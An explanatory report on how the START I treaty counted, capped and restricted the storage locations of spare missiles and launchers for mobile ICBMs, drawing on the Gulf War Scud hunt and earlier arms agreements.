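# START I limits on nondeployed mobile ICBMs and their storage sites

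## Why START I limited spare missiles for mobile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994, after the successor states that held Soviet weapons had joined it through the Lisbon Protocol. The parties completed the reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), and the treaty expired in December 2009.

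An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of their ICBMs in silos, concrete shafts in the ground that each hold one missile ready for launch. The Soviet Union also had ICBMs on mobile launchers, which are trucks (road-mobile) or railcars (rail-mobile) that carry and fire the missiles. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, sits in a tube in a submarine's hull. In the treaty, the word "launcher" covers silos, trucks, railcars and tubes.

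Seven years after it entered into force, START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs and SLBMs with their launchers, and heavy bombers) and 6,000 warheads attributed to them. No more than 1,100 of those warheads could be on deployed mobile ICBMs. The overall limits required deep cuts. In September 1990, the United States had 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads, and the Soviet Union had 2,500 and 10,271, according to the US government's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

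All these numbers cover deployed weapons. They exclude spare missiles, which the treaty calls "non-deployed", such as those in a depot or repair plant that belong to no deployed launcher. The treaty set no overall ceiling on spares for silos and submarines, but it restricted where they could be. It also restricted where spares for mobile launchers could be, and limited each side to 250 of them. This limit made up for a weakness in the way the two countries had counted missiles since the 1970s.

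### Counting launchers instead of missiles

Satellites cannot detect a missile stored in a shed, but they can observe the construction of a silo. Builders work in the open for months, clearing a site, digging a deep shaft, pouring concrete and laying roads. The arms agreements of the 1970s therefore set their limits on launchers. Each country could count the other's silos without permission, using its national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly reconnaissance satellites.

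START I kept this method for its central limits. Article III, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, counts every deployed launcher as holding one missile, whether or not it does, so a country could not lower its count by claiming that some of its silos were empty. The two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of deployed launchers for that type. The Soviet SS-18, the heaviest missile on either side, had 308 launchers and an agreed ten warheads, so it added 3,080 warheads to the Soviet total without anyone having to look inside a missile.

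The rule for new silos shows how heavily the method relied on what satellites can photograph. A silo counted once its builders had finished both the excavation and the concrete work, or twelve months after they broke ground, whichever came earlier.

All this rested on the assumption that a spare missile without a launcher has little military use. That is a good assumption for silo-based missiles. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden 200 extra SS-18s in warehouses. It would have needed 200 extra silos to fire them in a first salvo, and American analysts would have seen the construction. It could have reloaded existing silos with the spares, but the United States already knew where those silos were.

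### What mobile launchers changed

Mobile launchers undermine this assumption in several ways, the first being that they are harder to find. If cloud hides a silo from a satellite, the satellite can photograph it days later because the silo does not move, but a mobile launcher may have left by then. If analysts cannot tell whether photographs from two different days show two launchers or the same one twice, they cannot establish how many there are.

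A mobile launcher is also easier to build unseen than a silo, because workers assemble it under a factory roof, without any digging. The treaty's rules reflect this difference. They first applied the limits to a mobile launcher when it left its factory, and counted it as deployed when it reached a missile base's maintenance facility or drove out of a loading facility. A silo takes months to dig, but these events take minutes, so a satellite can record them only if it is overhead at the right moment.

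Most important for the spares, a crew can load a missile onto a mobile launcher anywhere they can bring a crane or loading vehicle, without needing a known site. An uncounted missile and an uncounted truck are each easy to hide and harmless alone, but together they make a usable weapon within hours, so the old assumption about spares fails. The missiles are also hard to identify from above. Soviet mobile ICBMs travelled in sealed tubes called launch canisters, and according to the government commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, satellites cannot tell a canister with a real missile from one with a training dummy.

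In early 1991, while the treaty was still under negotiation, the Gulf War showed how hard such launchers are to find. Iraq fired modified Scuds, short-range missiles of Soviet design, from mobile launchers at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The American-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq and put great effort into finding the launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, but many patrols found no Scud and bombed something else. About 1,460 strikes were aimed at Iraq's missile force, nearly half of them at fixed launch sites and at culverts and overpasses where a truck might hide. Aircrews described only about 215 as attacks on mobile launchers.

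Postwar analysis did not support the claims of success. The coalition reported strikes on about 100 mobile launchers, although Iraq had probably started with thirty-odd. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the finding of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American study of the air campaign, that most of the 100, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or other objects that looked like Scuds on sensors. The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft operating on their own had destroyed any mobile launchers.

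Mobile launchers were hard to find partly because the area to search grows with the square of the time since firing. A launcher that can drive five miles in ten minutes could by then be anywhere in an area of about 78 square miles. After half an hour at the same speed, the area is roughly 700 square miles. Iraqi crews also mixed decoys in with the real launchers, and UN observers could not tell the best decoys from a real launcher by eye at more than 25 yards.

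*Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a partly declassified Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, found that analysts had predicted the general launch areas well before the fighting began. Within a week they had narrowed them to a few "launch baskets", but even these were too large for aircraft to search effectively. The agency saw some effect, since Iraq fired at a slower rate than in its 1988 missile campaign against Iranian cities, but it would not call the comparison conclusive. It expected better intelligence to help slightly and doubted that any improvement would make mobile missiles as easy to target as fixed ones. It explicitly applied this lesson to Soviet mobile ICBMs.

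Counting Soviet mobile launchers in peacetime was in some ways easier than finding Scuds in Iraq. A pilot over western Iraq had minutes to find a truck whose crew was hiding it, while an analyst counting Soviet launchers had years, and the launchers spent much of that time at bases whose location he knew. But the Soviet Union was about fifty times the size of Iraq, and a count requires more than an attack does. An attacker has to find only the launcher he wants to destroy, whereas certifying that a country has no more than 300 requires grounds for believing that there is no 301st. The Scud search came more than a year after Washington had agreed in principle to allow mobile ICBMs, so it cannot explain why American negotiators worried about hidden stocks, but it does suggest that the worry was reasonable.

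### Reload and breakout

Spare missiles for mobile launchers create two dangers, and a rule that addresses one may do little about the other.

Reloading, which means putting a second missile on a launcher that has already fired, is a danger during a war. The treaty bans "rapid reload", which it defines as reloading a mobile launcher in under four hours or a silo in under twelve, and the systems for doing it. To reload quickly, a crew needs a surviving launcher, a spare missile nearby and the equipment to lift it into place. A treaty can therefore obstruct reloading by keeping spares far from launchers and limiting the number of spares and loading vehicles at each base.

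Breakout is a quick increase of usable forces above a treaty's limits, drawn from stocks that the limits did not count. It is a danger before a war or in a crisis that may lead to one. Each added weapon requires both a spare missile and a spare launcher, because the counted launchers already have missiles on them. The size of the stocks limits breakout. Storing the missiles and launchers far apart offers little protection, because a government that plans a breakout can spend weeks bringing them together.

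A hypothetical country has 300 declared road-mobile launchers, each with a single-warhead missile, and another 300 missiles in storage. By reloading, it could fire 600 missiles, but the second 300 would launch hours after the first, and only from launchers the enemy had not destroyed. If the country also had 300 uncounted launchers, it could have all 600 missiles ready to fire at once, before suffering any losses, while its declared total remained 300. This is much less likely with silos, because satellites can photograph the extra 300.

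According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the government commentary, the limits on spare missiles were meant either to inhibit rapid reload or to prevent breakout, in which a side adds uncounted launchers and missiles to its deployed force. The base-level rules are the main barrier to reload, and the ceiling of 250 spare missiles is mainly meant to prevent breakout.

In 1988, before START I was signed, Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned that verification did not address "the chief element of Soviet breakout potential, the legal spare and test missiles". Reason's *Defense* (1993) recalled his warning when the Senate was considering the follow-on treaty, START II. Aspin was describing missiles that the Soviet Union could openly keep for flight tests and replacements without breaking any agreement. Better satellites or more inspectors would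 not have helped, because there was no limit to check these missiles against.

### What SALT II and the INF Treaty had tried

Negotiators had faced this problem twice before. In SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, an ICBM intended for mobile launchers. It also agreed not to produce the missile's third stage. The SS-16 shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the Soviet Union was already deploying on trucks. An SS-20 with a third stage and a different front end would be close to an SS-16. Restricting launchers would not have been enough, because counting trucks could not show which missile a truck might carry in wartime.

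Article IV of SALT II also restricted spare missiles in general terms. Neither side was to supply its ICBM deployment areas with more missiles than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement, store missiles beyond normal deployment needs at launch sites, or develop systems for rapid reload. The START I rules recognisably developed from these undertakings. An agreed statement attached to the article defined normal deployment as one missile at each launcher, so storing a second missile at a launch site was a plain breach. But the treaty set no number for the maintenance, training and replacement allowance. If a government found forty spare missiles in a Soviet deployment area, away from the launch sites, it could complain that forty was excessive, the Soviet side could answer that its maintenance practices required forty, and nothing in the text would settle the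 dispute. The undertakings also covered only missiles near launchers, so a central depot could hold any number.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, went further in restricting where missiles could be. Until the two sides had destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, each deployed or spare missile had to be at a place on an agreed list or in transit between such places. A missile anywhere else was a violation regardless of how many its owner had, so the monitoring side could establish a breach with a single photograph, without arguing about totals.

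Because the INF Treaty reduced the banned types of missile to zero, any such missile found after the last elimination was illegal, wherever it was. START I would lack this advantage, since both countries would go on building and testing mobile ICBMs and keeping spares for years, and a spare missile in a depot would usually be legal. Rules about location could make a missile in the wrong place a violation, but they could not limit the number of missiles in permitted places, which was the number that mattered for breakout.

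### From a ban to a ceiling

The simplest solution was to ban mobile ICBMs, which the United States first proposed in 1985 and kept proposing for several years. The stated reason was verification, a serious concern, but a ban also suited the American position. The Soviet Union was deploying two mobile systems, the single-warhead SS-25 on trucks and the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains, while the United States had none in service. The Soviets would have had to give up their newest land-based missiles, while the United States would only have had to drop its plans for mobile ones.

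The Soviet government wanted to keep both missiles because they could survive an attack. Many American strategists agreed that mobile missiles reduce the pressure on both sides to fire first, and this is the best reason for thinking that a ban would have been a mistake. Because everyone knows where silos are, they are easy to count and easy to target. If an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo, a single ten-warhead missile can threaten five of the other side's missiles, so the side that shoots first has an advantage. A government whose silos face such an attack has a reason to launch on an early and perhaps mistaken warning. A government with missiles on the move can wait, since no attacker can be sure of destroying them, and its opponent gains less by striking first.

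*The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 1988, argued that moving American missiles out of fixed sites would improve their chances of surviving until launch against the newest Soviet missiles. While the United States was proposing to ban mobile ICBMs, its Air Force was planning to put the ten-warhead MX, also called Peacekeeper, on trains and a new Small ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman, on hardened vehicles that could travel on and off roads.

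The Bush administration resolved the contradiction through a bargain with Congress. *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, a June 1989 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, described the terms. The administration would find almost $1 billion more for Midgetman over four years, and Congress would approve money for both Midgetman and the rail-mobile MX. The administration would then drop its proposed ban on mobile missiles and propose limits with means of verifying them. The piece condemned the arrangement as bad budgeting, bad strategy and bad arms control. In September 1989, at a meeting of foreign ministers in Wyoming, the United States withdrew its proposed ban on condition that Congress fund the American mobile missiles.

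The United States never deployed mobile ICBMs. The treaty lists the Peacekeeper as an ICBM for mobile launchers, although the United States had not tested or deployed it in that form. The limits on deployed mobile missiles therefore restrained only the Soviet Union and later Russia. They were loose at first, because neither side exceeded the limit of 1,100 mobile warheads when the treaty was signed.

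Survival and verification conflict for mobile missiles on launchers, because whatever hides a missile from an attacker also hides it from an inspector. In the Scud search, for example, the Americans failed to find launchers that Iraq had because they were hard to find. Spares in storage do not present the same conflict. A spare in a warehouse at a declared address is as good a target as a silo, so it does not deter a first strike. A government that fully accepts the case for mobile missiles can therefore still agree to keep few spares. It needs some, because missiles age and crews need to test them, so the parties had to decide how many to allow.

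Experts disagreed about how confidently the United States could count mobile ICBMs. *Verifying START*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties, acknowledged that mobile ICBMs were harder to count than silos but considered the agreed measures adequate. It argued that both sides would keep such large forces that only large-scale cheating could matter militarily, and that this would be easy to detect. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that the United States could monitor most of the treaty well, but told senators to expect "less than high confidence" in some areas, listing nondeployed mobile ICBMs first.

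## Defining a spare missile and setting the ceilings

To apply a limit of 250 spare missiles, both sides must agree on what one missile is and when it starts to count. An ICBM may be stored in three pieces, in transit across the country in a sealed canister, or on a trolley beside the truck that normally carries it. Two governments counting the same stock honestly could reach different totals, so the treaty settled in advance how to count these cases.

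The treaty's glossary, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines a nondeployed ICBM as one that is not in a deployed launcher and does not count as being in one under the treaty. The second condition lets the parties classify a missile by rule when nobody can see where it is. The category is wider than the word "spare" suggests. The government commentary on the glossary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, lists missiles in storage, under repair, in transit, at test ranges and space launch sites, and awaiting destruction.

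### Counting one missile

Under Article III, the limits start to apply to an ICBM when it first leaves its factory, and they still apply if it later returns for repair. Counting missiles inside the factory would require deciding when a partly assembled missile becomes a complete one. Counting them as they leave avoids that dispute, and foreign inspectors can be stationed at the exit.

START I counted missiles according to how their owner stored and moved them. If the owner kept a type in separate stages, each first stage counted as one missile. If the owner kept it assembled in a launch canister, each missile in its canister counted as one. The treaty counted all existing American missiles by their first stages and all Soviet ICBMs except the SS-13 in their canisters. It counted Soviet SLBMs, which the navy kept assembled but without canisters, as assembled missiles.

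A missile cannot launch without its first stage, so counting first stages prevents an owner from lowering its total by taking missiles apart. Upper stages alone are not counted. Ten first stages count as ten missiles, even if the owner has no upper stages for them.

If only assembled missiles in canisters count, a country could store fifty first stages and fifty sets of upper stages separately and have a total of zero. Counting first stages avoids this problem. The parties addressed it in the Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement, one of 38 legally binding clarifications annexed to the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, it allows a missile counted by canister to be outside its canister, or its first stage to be separated from the rest, only at a few kinds of place, such as factories, motor test sites and destruction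 sites. If either happened anywhere else, all missiles of that type would from then on be counted by their first stages, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The treaty also presumes that a canister contains a missile from the time it first leaves the facility where the missile was loaded until the missile is launched or removed for destruction. Soviet negotiators insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile, and the presumption fit that position. It also served the American aim of effective verification, because an American analyst who photographed a Soviet canister could count one missile without knowing what was inside.

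Canisters on static display or holding training models are exceptions. A training model is an inert full-size copy, and inspectors must be able to see that it differs from a real missile. The treaty does not confine training models to declared sites, so if a satellite photographed a canister at an undeclared site, the owner could truthfully say it held a training model. According to the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, the owner would then be expected to try to prove it, perhaps by offering a visit.

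If a crew lifts an SS-25 off its truck launcher, for example to replace a faulty part, the launcher still counts as holding a missile. Counting the removed missile as a spare would count it twice. To avoid this, Article III treats the missile as still on its launcher while it remains at that base and no other missile has taken its place.

If the soldiers load a replacement, the missile on the trolley becomes a spare. It also becomes a spare if they send it to a repair plant, but the empty truck still counts as carrying a missile. The count is then one too high, which disadvantages the owner, so the owner has no reason to cause the error deliberately.

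Mobile launchers can also be spares, so they needed a similar rule. Each base may hold two spare launchers for each type of missile it operates. Any additional launcher counts as deployed when it reaches the maintenance facility, even if it is empty. A third empty SS-24 launcher would add ten warheads to its owner's total.

### Which missiles came under the 250

The ceiling applies to spare missiles "for mobile launchers", a category the treaty defines by missile type. If any missile of a type has ever been placed on a mobile launcher or launched from one, or if the owner has declared the type to be mobile, every missile of that type falls into this category.

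Because the treaty lists the Peacekeeper as a mobile type, spare Peacekeepers counted toward the limit of 250, even though all the deployed ones were in silos. The warheads on the Peacekeepers in silos did not count toward the limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. The commentary on the glossary treats the SS-24 the same way, since the Soviet Union had it in silos as well as on trains.

A satellite can show whether a deployed missile's launcher is a silo or a railcar, but a spare missile has no launcher to show where it will go. If spares for silo-based SS-24s had been exempt, the Soviet Union could have stored any number of them as silo spares and later put them on trains.

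A country could withdraw a new type from the mobile class if no missile of that type had been on a mobile launcher or flown from one. In the commentary's example, the United States could declare its Small ICBM mobile to keep mobile basing possible, then reverse the declaration if it later chose silos. This rule covered only new types, so the Peacekeeper remained in the mobile class.

Under the Thirty-seventh Agreed Statement, retired mobile missiles with one warhead did not count toward the ceiling of 250. A type was retired when its owner had converted or destroyed every launcher on which it was deployed, although launchers for tests and space flights could remain. When the parties signed, the SS-25 was the only deployed missile that could qualify. All spare SS-25s counted as long as one SS-25 launcher remained deployed, but once the last was converted or destroyed, Moscow could have kept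 every remaining SS-25 in storage.

The exemption has some justification. The treaty bans further production of a retired mobile type, so the stock can only shrink, and the missiles must still stay at permitted places, which can no longer include missile bases. Each exempt missile also carries only one warhead, whereas a retired SS-24, which carries ten, remains under the ceiling. But the case for the exemption depends on the launchers being gone, and the ceiling existed partly because the United States could not be sure of finding every mobile launcher.

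Five examples show how the rules work together:

- An SS-25 in its canister is on a train from the factory to a depot. It is a spare and counts toward the 250, because it has left the factory and is not on a launcher.
- A Peacekeeper's first stage is in an Air Force store, and its upper stages are in another state. The first stage counts as one spare missile toward the 250, and the upper stages count as nothing.
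- An SS-25 is on a trolley at its base, next to its empty truck. It is still a deployed missile. If the crew puts another missile on the truck, it becomes one of the two spare SS-25s that the base may hold.
- A canister is lying at a test range after its SS-25 has flown. It no longer counts as a missile.
- A Trident II, an American submarine missile, is in a storage depot. It is a spare, so it must be at a permitted place, but it does not count toward the 250.

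### The ceilings

Article IV, in the text from the US State Department, sets the following limits for each side.

| Item | Ceiling | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | 250, of which at most 125 for rail launchers | Breakout |
| Spare mobile launchers | 110, of which at most 18 rail launchers | Breakout |
| Spare missiles at a mobile base's maintenance facility | 2 of each type at that base | Reload |
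| Spare launchers at the same facility | 2 for each type, stored apart from the spare missiles | Breakout |
| Spare mobile launchers at training facilities | 40, with only training models on them | Breakout |
| ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35 for the first seven years, then 25 | Breakout |
| Transporter-loaders | 30 | Reload |

The limits overlap. The 110 launchers include those at training facilities, limited to 40, and mobile test launchers, which a separate rule limits to 20. A country that used both allowances in full would have 50 spare launchers left for all its bases, repair plants, depots and launcher factories.

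The limit of two spare missiles of each type at a mobile base allows routine replacement but is too low to supply a second salvo. The treaty also requires the base to store spare missiles and spare launchers separately. According to the commentary, this makes it harder to enlarge the deployed force quickly by combining the two, and provides assurance that the launchers really are spares.

The launchers at training facilities are real launchers that could carry and fire missiles, so the treaty allows only training models on them and forbids them to leave the facility while carrying those models. A "mobile training launcher", by contrast, is a full-scale copy that cannot fire a missile and must look different from a real launcher in satellite photographs. These copies and training silos share a separate limit of 60. The parties allowed no more than 12 real launchers at Plesetsk, where an existing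 training facility was close to a test range and its missiles.

Test ranges need live missiles, but a missile ready for a test flight is also nearly ready for war. The limit on missiles at test ranges therefore allows enough for a testing programme. It falls after seven years, as does the number of test launchers allowed. A deployed mobile launcher may also visit a test range with its missile, and its owner can count it during the visit as either deployed or a test launcher. If it is counted as deployed, it may stay for no more than 45 days, with at most three road launchers and three rail launchers visiting at once.

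A transporter-loader can carry an assembled missile and load it directly onto a mobile launcher away from the places where spares may be kept. Without one, the launcher has to go to the spare missile, at a declared site that an enemy can target. The treaty bans transporter-loaders for rail-mobile missiles and for road-mobile missiles with more than one warhead. It allows each side 30 for single-warhead road-mobile missiles. Each deployment area or test range may have two for each such type, and six more may be elsewhere.

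These limits support the ban on rapid reload, which prohibits reloading a mobile launcher within four hours, or a silo within twelve, after a missile has left it, whether the crew fired the missile or removed it. A crew that swaps one missile for another in three hours during peacetime maintenance therefore breaks the ban, so soldiers cannot rehearse a fast reload as part of maintenance.

The ban does not cover slower reloading, so a crew that takes five hours complies with it, although a second missile would still be useful in a nuclear war after that delay. The ban is also difficult to enforce, because the other side cannot time reloads if a government never practises them in the open. Limits on spare missiles and loading vehicles are easier to check, since an inspector can count them at a base on an ordinary day. The parties set no comparable time for submarines and bombers, which they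 considered incapable of reloading and attacking again quickly.

### What the two sides had in 1990

The Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's shared database, recorded both countries' forces as of 1 September 1990. Public summaries focus on deployed weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' chart (1991) covers the missiles, bombers and warheads under the central limits, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* compares deployed warheads in 1990 and 2000. Neither shows how close each side was to the limit of 250 spare missiles.

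The United States had 500 warheads on Peacekeepers in 1990, or 50 missiles at ten warheads each. The Peacekeeper was its only mobile type, so the ceiling allowed five spares for every deployed missile, which left ample room for maintenance and testing.

The treaty allowed seven years to reach the central limits, with intermediate targets after three and five years, but Article IV sets no such schedule for the ceiling of 250 spares. Each side had to comply from the day the treaty entered into force. This weakly suggests that neither government expected to have to destroy many spares to meet the ceiling, although the long delay before entry into force gave both more time to prepare.

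Each side could have up to 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles, though neither had more than ten in September 1990. The ceiling was meant to protect the inspection system, since inspectors with a fixed number of visits per year could learn little if the other side kept declaring new depots.

All these data describe a single day, eleven months before the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* notes that they include the SS-N-17, a Soviet submarine missile, although the Soviet Union eliminated the missile's last 12 launchers before the signing. Updated data were due 30 days after the treaty entered into force.

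### How many warheads the spares could add

The ceilings limited missiles and launchers, but the military effect of a breakout would depend on warheads. The calculations below assume that every missile for a rail launcher is an SS-24 with ten warheads, the most the treaty allowed on any missile, and that every missile for a road launcher is an SS-25 with one. They also assume that every missile works, that crews are available, and that the owner has enough nuclear warheads in storage, which START I did not count.

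For a breakout that uses only the permitted spare launchers, the owner puts a missile on each of the 110, including all 18 rail launchers:

18 × 10 + 92 × 1 = 272 extra warheads

That is about 4.5 percent of the 6,000 warheads that the treaty allowed. For a reload that uses every permitted spare missile, the sum is much larger:

125 × 10 + 125 × 1 = 1,375 warheads

These 1,375 warheads equal about 23 percent of the treaty's overall limit of 6,000 and exceed the 1,100 it allowed on all deployed mobile missiles. The total includes the 272 warheads on missiles that could be placed on the spare launchers. If the owner has already put 110 missiles on those launchers, 107 rail missiles and 33 road missiles remain for reloading, and they carry the other 1,103 warheads.

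The limits on rail systems substantially lower both the breakout and reload figures. If all 110 spare launchers could be rail launchers, the breakout figure would be 1,100 instead of 272. If all 250 spare missiles could be SS-24s, the reload figure would be 2,500 instead of 1,375. Both figures also assume that the SS-25 remains the typical road-mobile missile. A new road-mobile type with several warheads would raise both, and Article IV sets no separate limit on spares for such a type.

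The figure of 272 overstates what a country could use quickly, because most of the 110 launchers would not be near a suitable missile. Up to 40 could be at training facilities, carrying dummy missiles. Others could be in factories, repair plants or depots, and the treaty requires these to be well away from stores of the same type of missile. The launchers at bases matter most for a fast breakout, because a few spare missiles are close by.

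Suppose a country has ten road-mobile bases and three rail-mobile bases, each with one type of missile. With two spare missiles and two spare launchers at each base, the bases could prepare 20 road missiles and 6 rail missiles, carrying 80 warheads in total. Test ranges, where missiles and launchers are also kept together, could add more. To approach 272 warheads, the country would have to move missiles and launchers between distant sites, which takes longer and gives satellites more to photograph.

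The reload figure also has a weakness, because 1,250 of the 1,375 warheads are on missiles for rail launchers, for which the treaty bans transporter-loaders. A government that had obeyed the ban until war began would have to bring its trains to declared facilities to reload them, and an enemy would probably have attacked those facilities already. For road-mobile launchers, 30 transporter-loaders could carry 30 single-warhead missiles at a time. The limit of 1,100 warheads would also allow a country to deploy at most 110 rail launchers with SS-24s, so even if all of them survived, they could not take 125 reloads in one round.

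The spares could therefore carry at most 1,375 warheads, though that total is a poor forecast of a second salvo. It shows why negotiators paid attention to the spares. Without a ceiling on spare missiles, the number of warheads they could carry would have had no limit, and a large enough stock could have made the limit on deployed warheads much less important.

### Why limit missiles as well as launchers

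A limit of 110 spare launchers is enough to constrain a breakout that uses only declared equipment, because a spare missile cannot fly without a launcher. The number of extra missiles ready to fire is the number of spare missiles or spare launchers, whichever is smaller. With 250 spare missiles and 110 spare launchers, that number is 110. It would still be 110 with 1,000 spare missiles, because 890 of them would have no launcher.

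The launcher limit does much less to prevent reloading. Each launcher that survives its first shot can fire again, so the number of follow-up shots depends on how many launchers survive, how long the war lasts and how many spare missiles there are. Of these, a treaty can limit only the number of spare missiles in peacetime. A country with 300 deployed mobile launchers and 1,000 spare missiles could in principle reload every launcher three times without building more launchers.

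The missile ceiling also gives some protection if the launcher count is wrong. Suppose a country has its 110 permitted spare launchers and has secretly built 300 more. It could add 410 weapons to its deployed force if spare missiles were unlimited, but only 250 if it kept to the limit of 250 missiles. The other 160 launchers would have no missiles for a first salvo unless the country also cheated on missiles.

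The protection is limited, because a country that hid 100 launchers could still arm all of them and its 110 declared ones without exceeding 250 missiles. A missile ceiling of 110 would have removed this margin, but it would have left fewer missiles for tests and repairs, especially since missiles in transit or awaiting destruction also counted toward the limit. The government commentary explains the purpose of the ceiling but does not derive the number 250. The number is best understood as a compromise between a stock large enough for normal operations and one small enough to limit the damage from cheating.

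Mobile launchers are hard to count, as the Gulf War had shown, but the parties could count missiles as they left the factory. The treaty combined the two methods rather than relying only on finding launchers. When a country declared a missile type to be mobile, the other side gained the right to post permanent monitors at the factory that assembled it. The commentary describes this monitoring as necessary to verify the limits on spare mobile missiles. To keep a hidden stock, a country then had to deceive the other side about both missiles and launchers, which were made in different factories.

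### Missiles for silos and submarines

START I limited the number of spare mobile ICBMs. For silo and submarine missiles, it controlled where spares were kept but not how many there were.

Even those missiles were subject to some local numerical limits. For each type of missile it housed, a silo base could keep either two spare missiles and six sets of loading equipment or four spare missiles and two sets. Since a reload needs both a missile and a set of equipment, either choice let crews reload only two silos of that type at once. The parties offered the choice to fit existing Soviet practice, while American bases already kept two spares. Test ranges had their shared limit of 35 and later 25 missiles, and a space launch site could hold no more missiles than it had launchers. Submarine bases had no limit on spare missiles.

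The treaty set no overall limit on nondeployed missiles because silos and submarines were easier to count than mobile launchers. But a country could have undermined the ceiling of 250 nondeployed mobile ICBMs by putting missiles from a large uncapped stock on trucks or trains. The treaty therefore forbids a country to convert SLBMs into mobile ICBMs, load them on mobile launchers or fire them from such launchers. It also forbids deploying an ICBM type on mobile launchers unless its owner has declared it mobile, with one exception for single-warhead missiles that requires the other side's consent.

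Because the treaty set no total limit on nondeployed missiles, the two sides could also cut their deployed forces without destroying every missile they removed. The Soviet Union had to reduce its 308 SS-18 silos to 154 by destroying the rest, but it did not have to destroy the missiles that had been in them. It could lawfully have moved 154 SS-18s into storage, where they would have stopped counting toward the central limits. At ten warheads each, these missiles could have carried 1,540 warheads, more than all the permitted spares for mobile launchers together.

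According to the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, the ceiling of 250 spare mobile missiles was the only provision in the treaty that required the destruction of any ballistic missile. If a country with 120 spare SS-24s took 20 rail launchers out of service, their missiles would become spares and raise the total to 140. The limit for rail missiles is 125, so the country would have to destroy 15 missiles under agreed procedures or use them up in flight tests.

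## Choosing where spare missiles may be kept

A limit of 250 spare missiles would have meant little if either side could have kept them anywhere, because the Soviet Union covered about 22 million square kilometres and a missile in its canister fits in a long shed. Paragraphs 8 to 12 of Article IV, in the US State Department's text, list the kinds of place where spares may be kept, set minimum distances between some of those places, and limit how long a missile may be in transit. They also restrict the rocket motors from which a hidden workshop could build a missile.

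The rules are meant to slow the reloading of launchers that have fired, keep spare missiles away from spare launchers, give inspectors a finite list of sites, and make even one missile in the wrong place a violation, regardless of the total number.

### The permitted places

Paragraph 9 lists the only places where spare missiles may be kept and, separately, the only places where spare mobile launchers may be kept. Army barracks and railway sidings are on neither list, so they may not hold any spares.

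| Kind of place | Spare missiles | Spare mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance facility of a mobile missile base | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance facility of a silo base | Yes | No |
| Submarine base or SLBM loading facility | Yes | No |
| ICBM loading facility | Yes | Yes |
| Missile factory, repair plant or store | Yes | No |
| Launcher factory, repair plant or store | No | Yes |
| Site for converting or destroying missiles | Yes | No |
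| Site for converting or destroying mobile launchers | No | Yes |
| Training facility | No | Yes |
| Test range | Yes | Yes |
| Space launch facility | Yes | Yes |

Four kinds of site may hold both missiles and launchers. Three have numerical limits: a base has an allowance of two, test ranges have caps, and a space launch site may hold no more missiles than launchers. The fourth is the loading facility, where missiles are put on launchers. A mobile launcher counts as deployed once it leaves this facility.

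The treaty also lets crews move a silo missile within its base, because moving a replacement from the maintenance facility to the silo would otherwise require a formal transit notice. SLBMs aboard a supply ship or storage crane count as being at the submarine base to which the ship or crane belongs, even if it is somewhere else. Prototypes, which are missiles too early in development to count under the treaty, are banned from missile and submarine bases. According to the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, this avoids the suspicion of a secret deployment.

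Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements*, each side gave the coordinates of its facilities to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, adding seconds when two similar places lay within a minute of each other. A minute of latitude is almost two kilometres, so coordinates this precise can identify a depot but not its boundaries, which agreed site diagrams show. The US government kept the agreement containing the coordinates and diagrams classified, so outsiders could not check satellite photographs against them.

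In May 1996 the parties used the U.S. State Department's *Joint Statement Number S-1* (1996) to redraw the boundary of the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a base for road-mobile missiles. The diagram of the rail-missile base at Bershet' omitted some railway spurs connected to the main line. According to the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the United States dropped its questions on the understanding that nobody would use those spurs to base, store or maintain the weapons and equipment declared for the base. Without that understanding, a few hundred metres of unlisted track could have held missile trains outside the inspected area.

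### One missile in the wrong place

An accuser can prove a breach of paragraph 9, like a breach of the INF Treaty's location rule, by finding just one missile at an unlisted location. To prove that a country has more than 250 spare mobile missiles, the accuser has to find 251 and show that none of them is on the deployed list.

A 1996 exchange illustrates the difference. Russia planned to destroy solid-fuel missiles at a proposed facility in Perm', with help from an American programme that paid for such work. The United States wanted the missiles destroyed, but its delegation warned that even "a limited number of mobile ICBMs at Perm'" would be inconsistent with Russia's assurances if Russia did not observe the location rules. This objection did not depend on how many spares Russia had elsewhere.

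In practice, proof was harder than the rule suggests, because a canister photographed at an unlisted place might hold only a training model.

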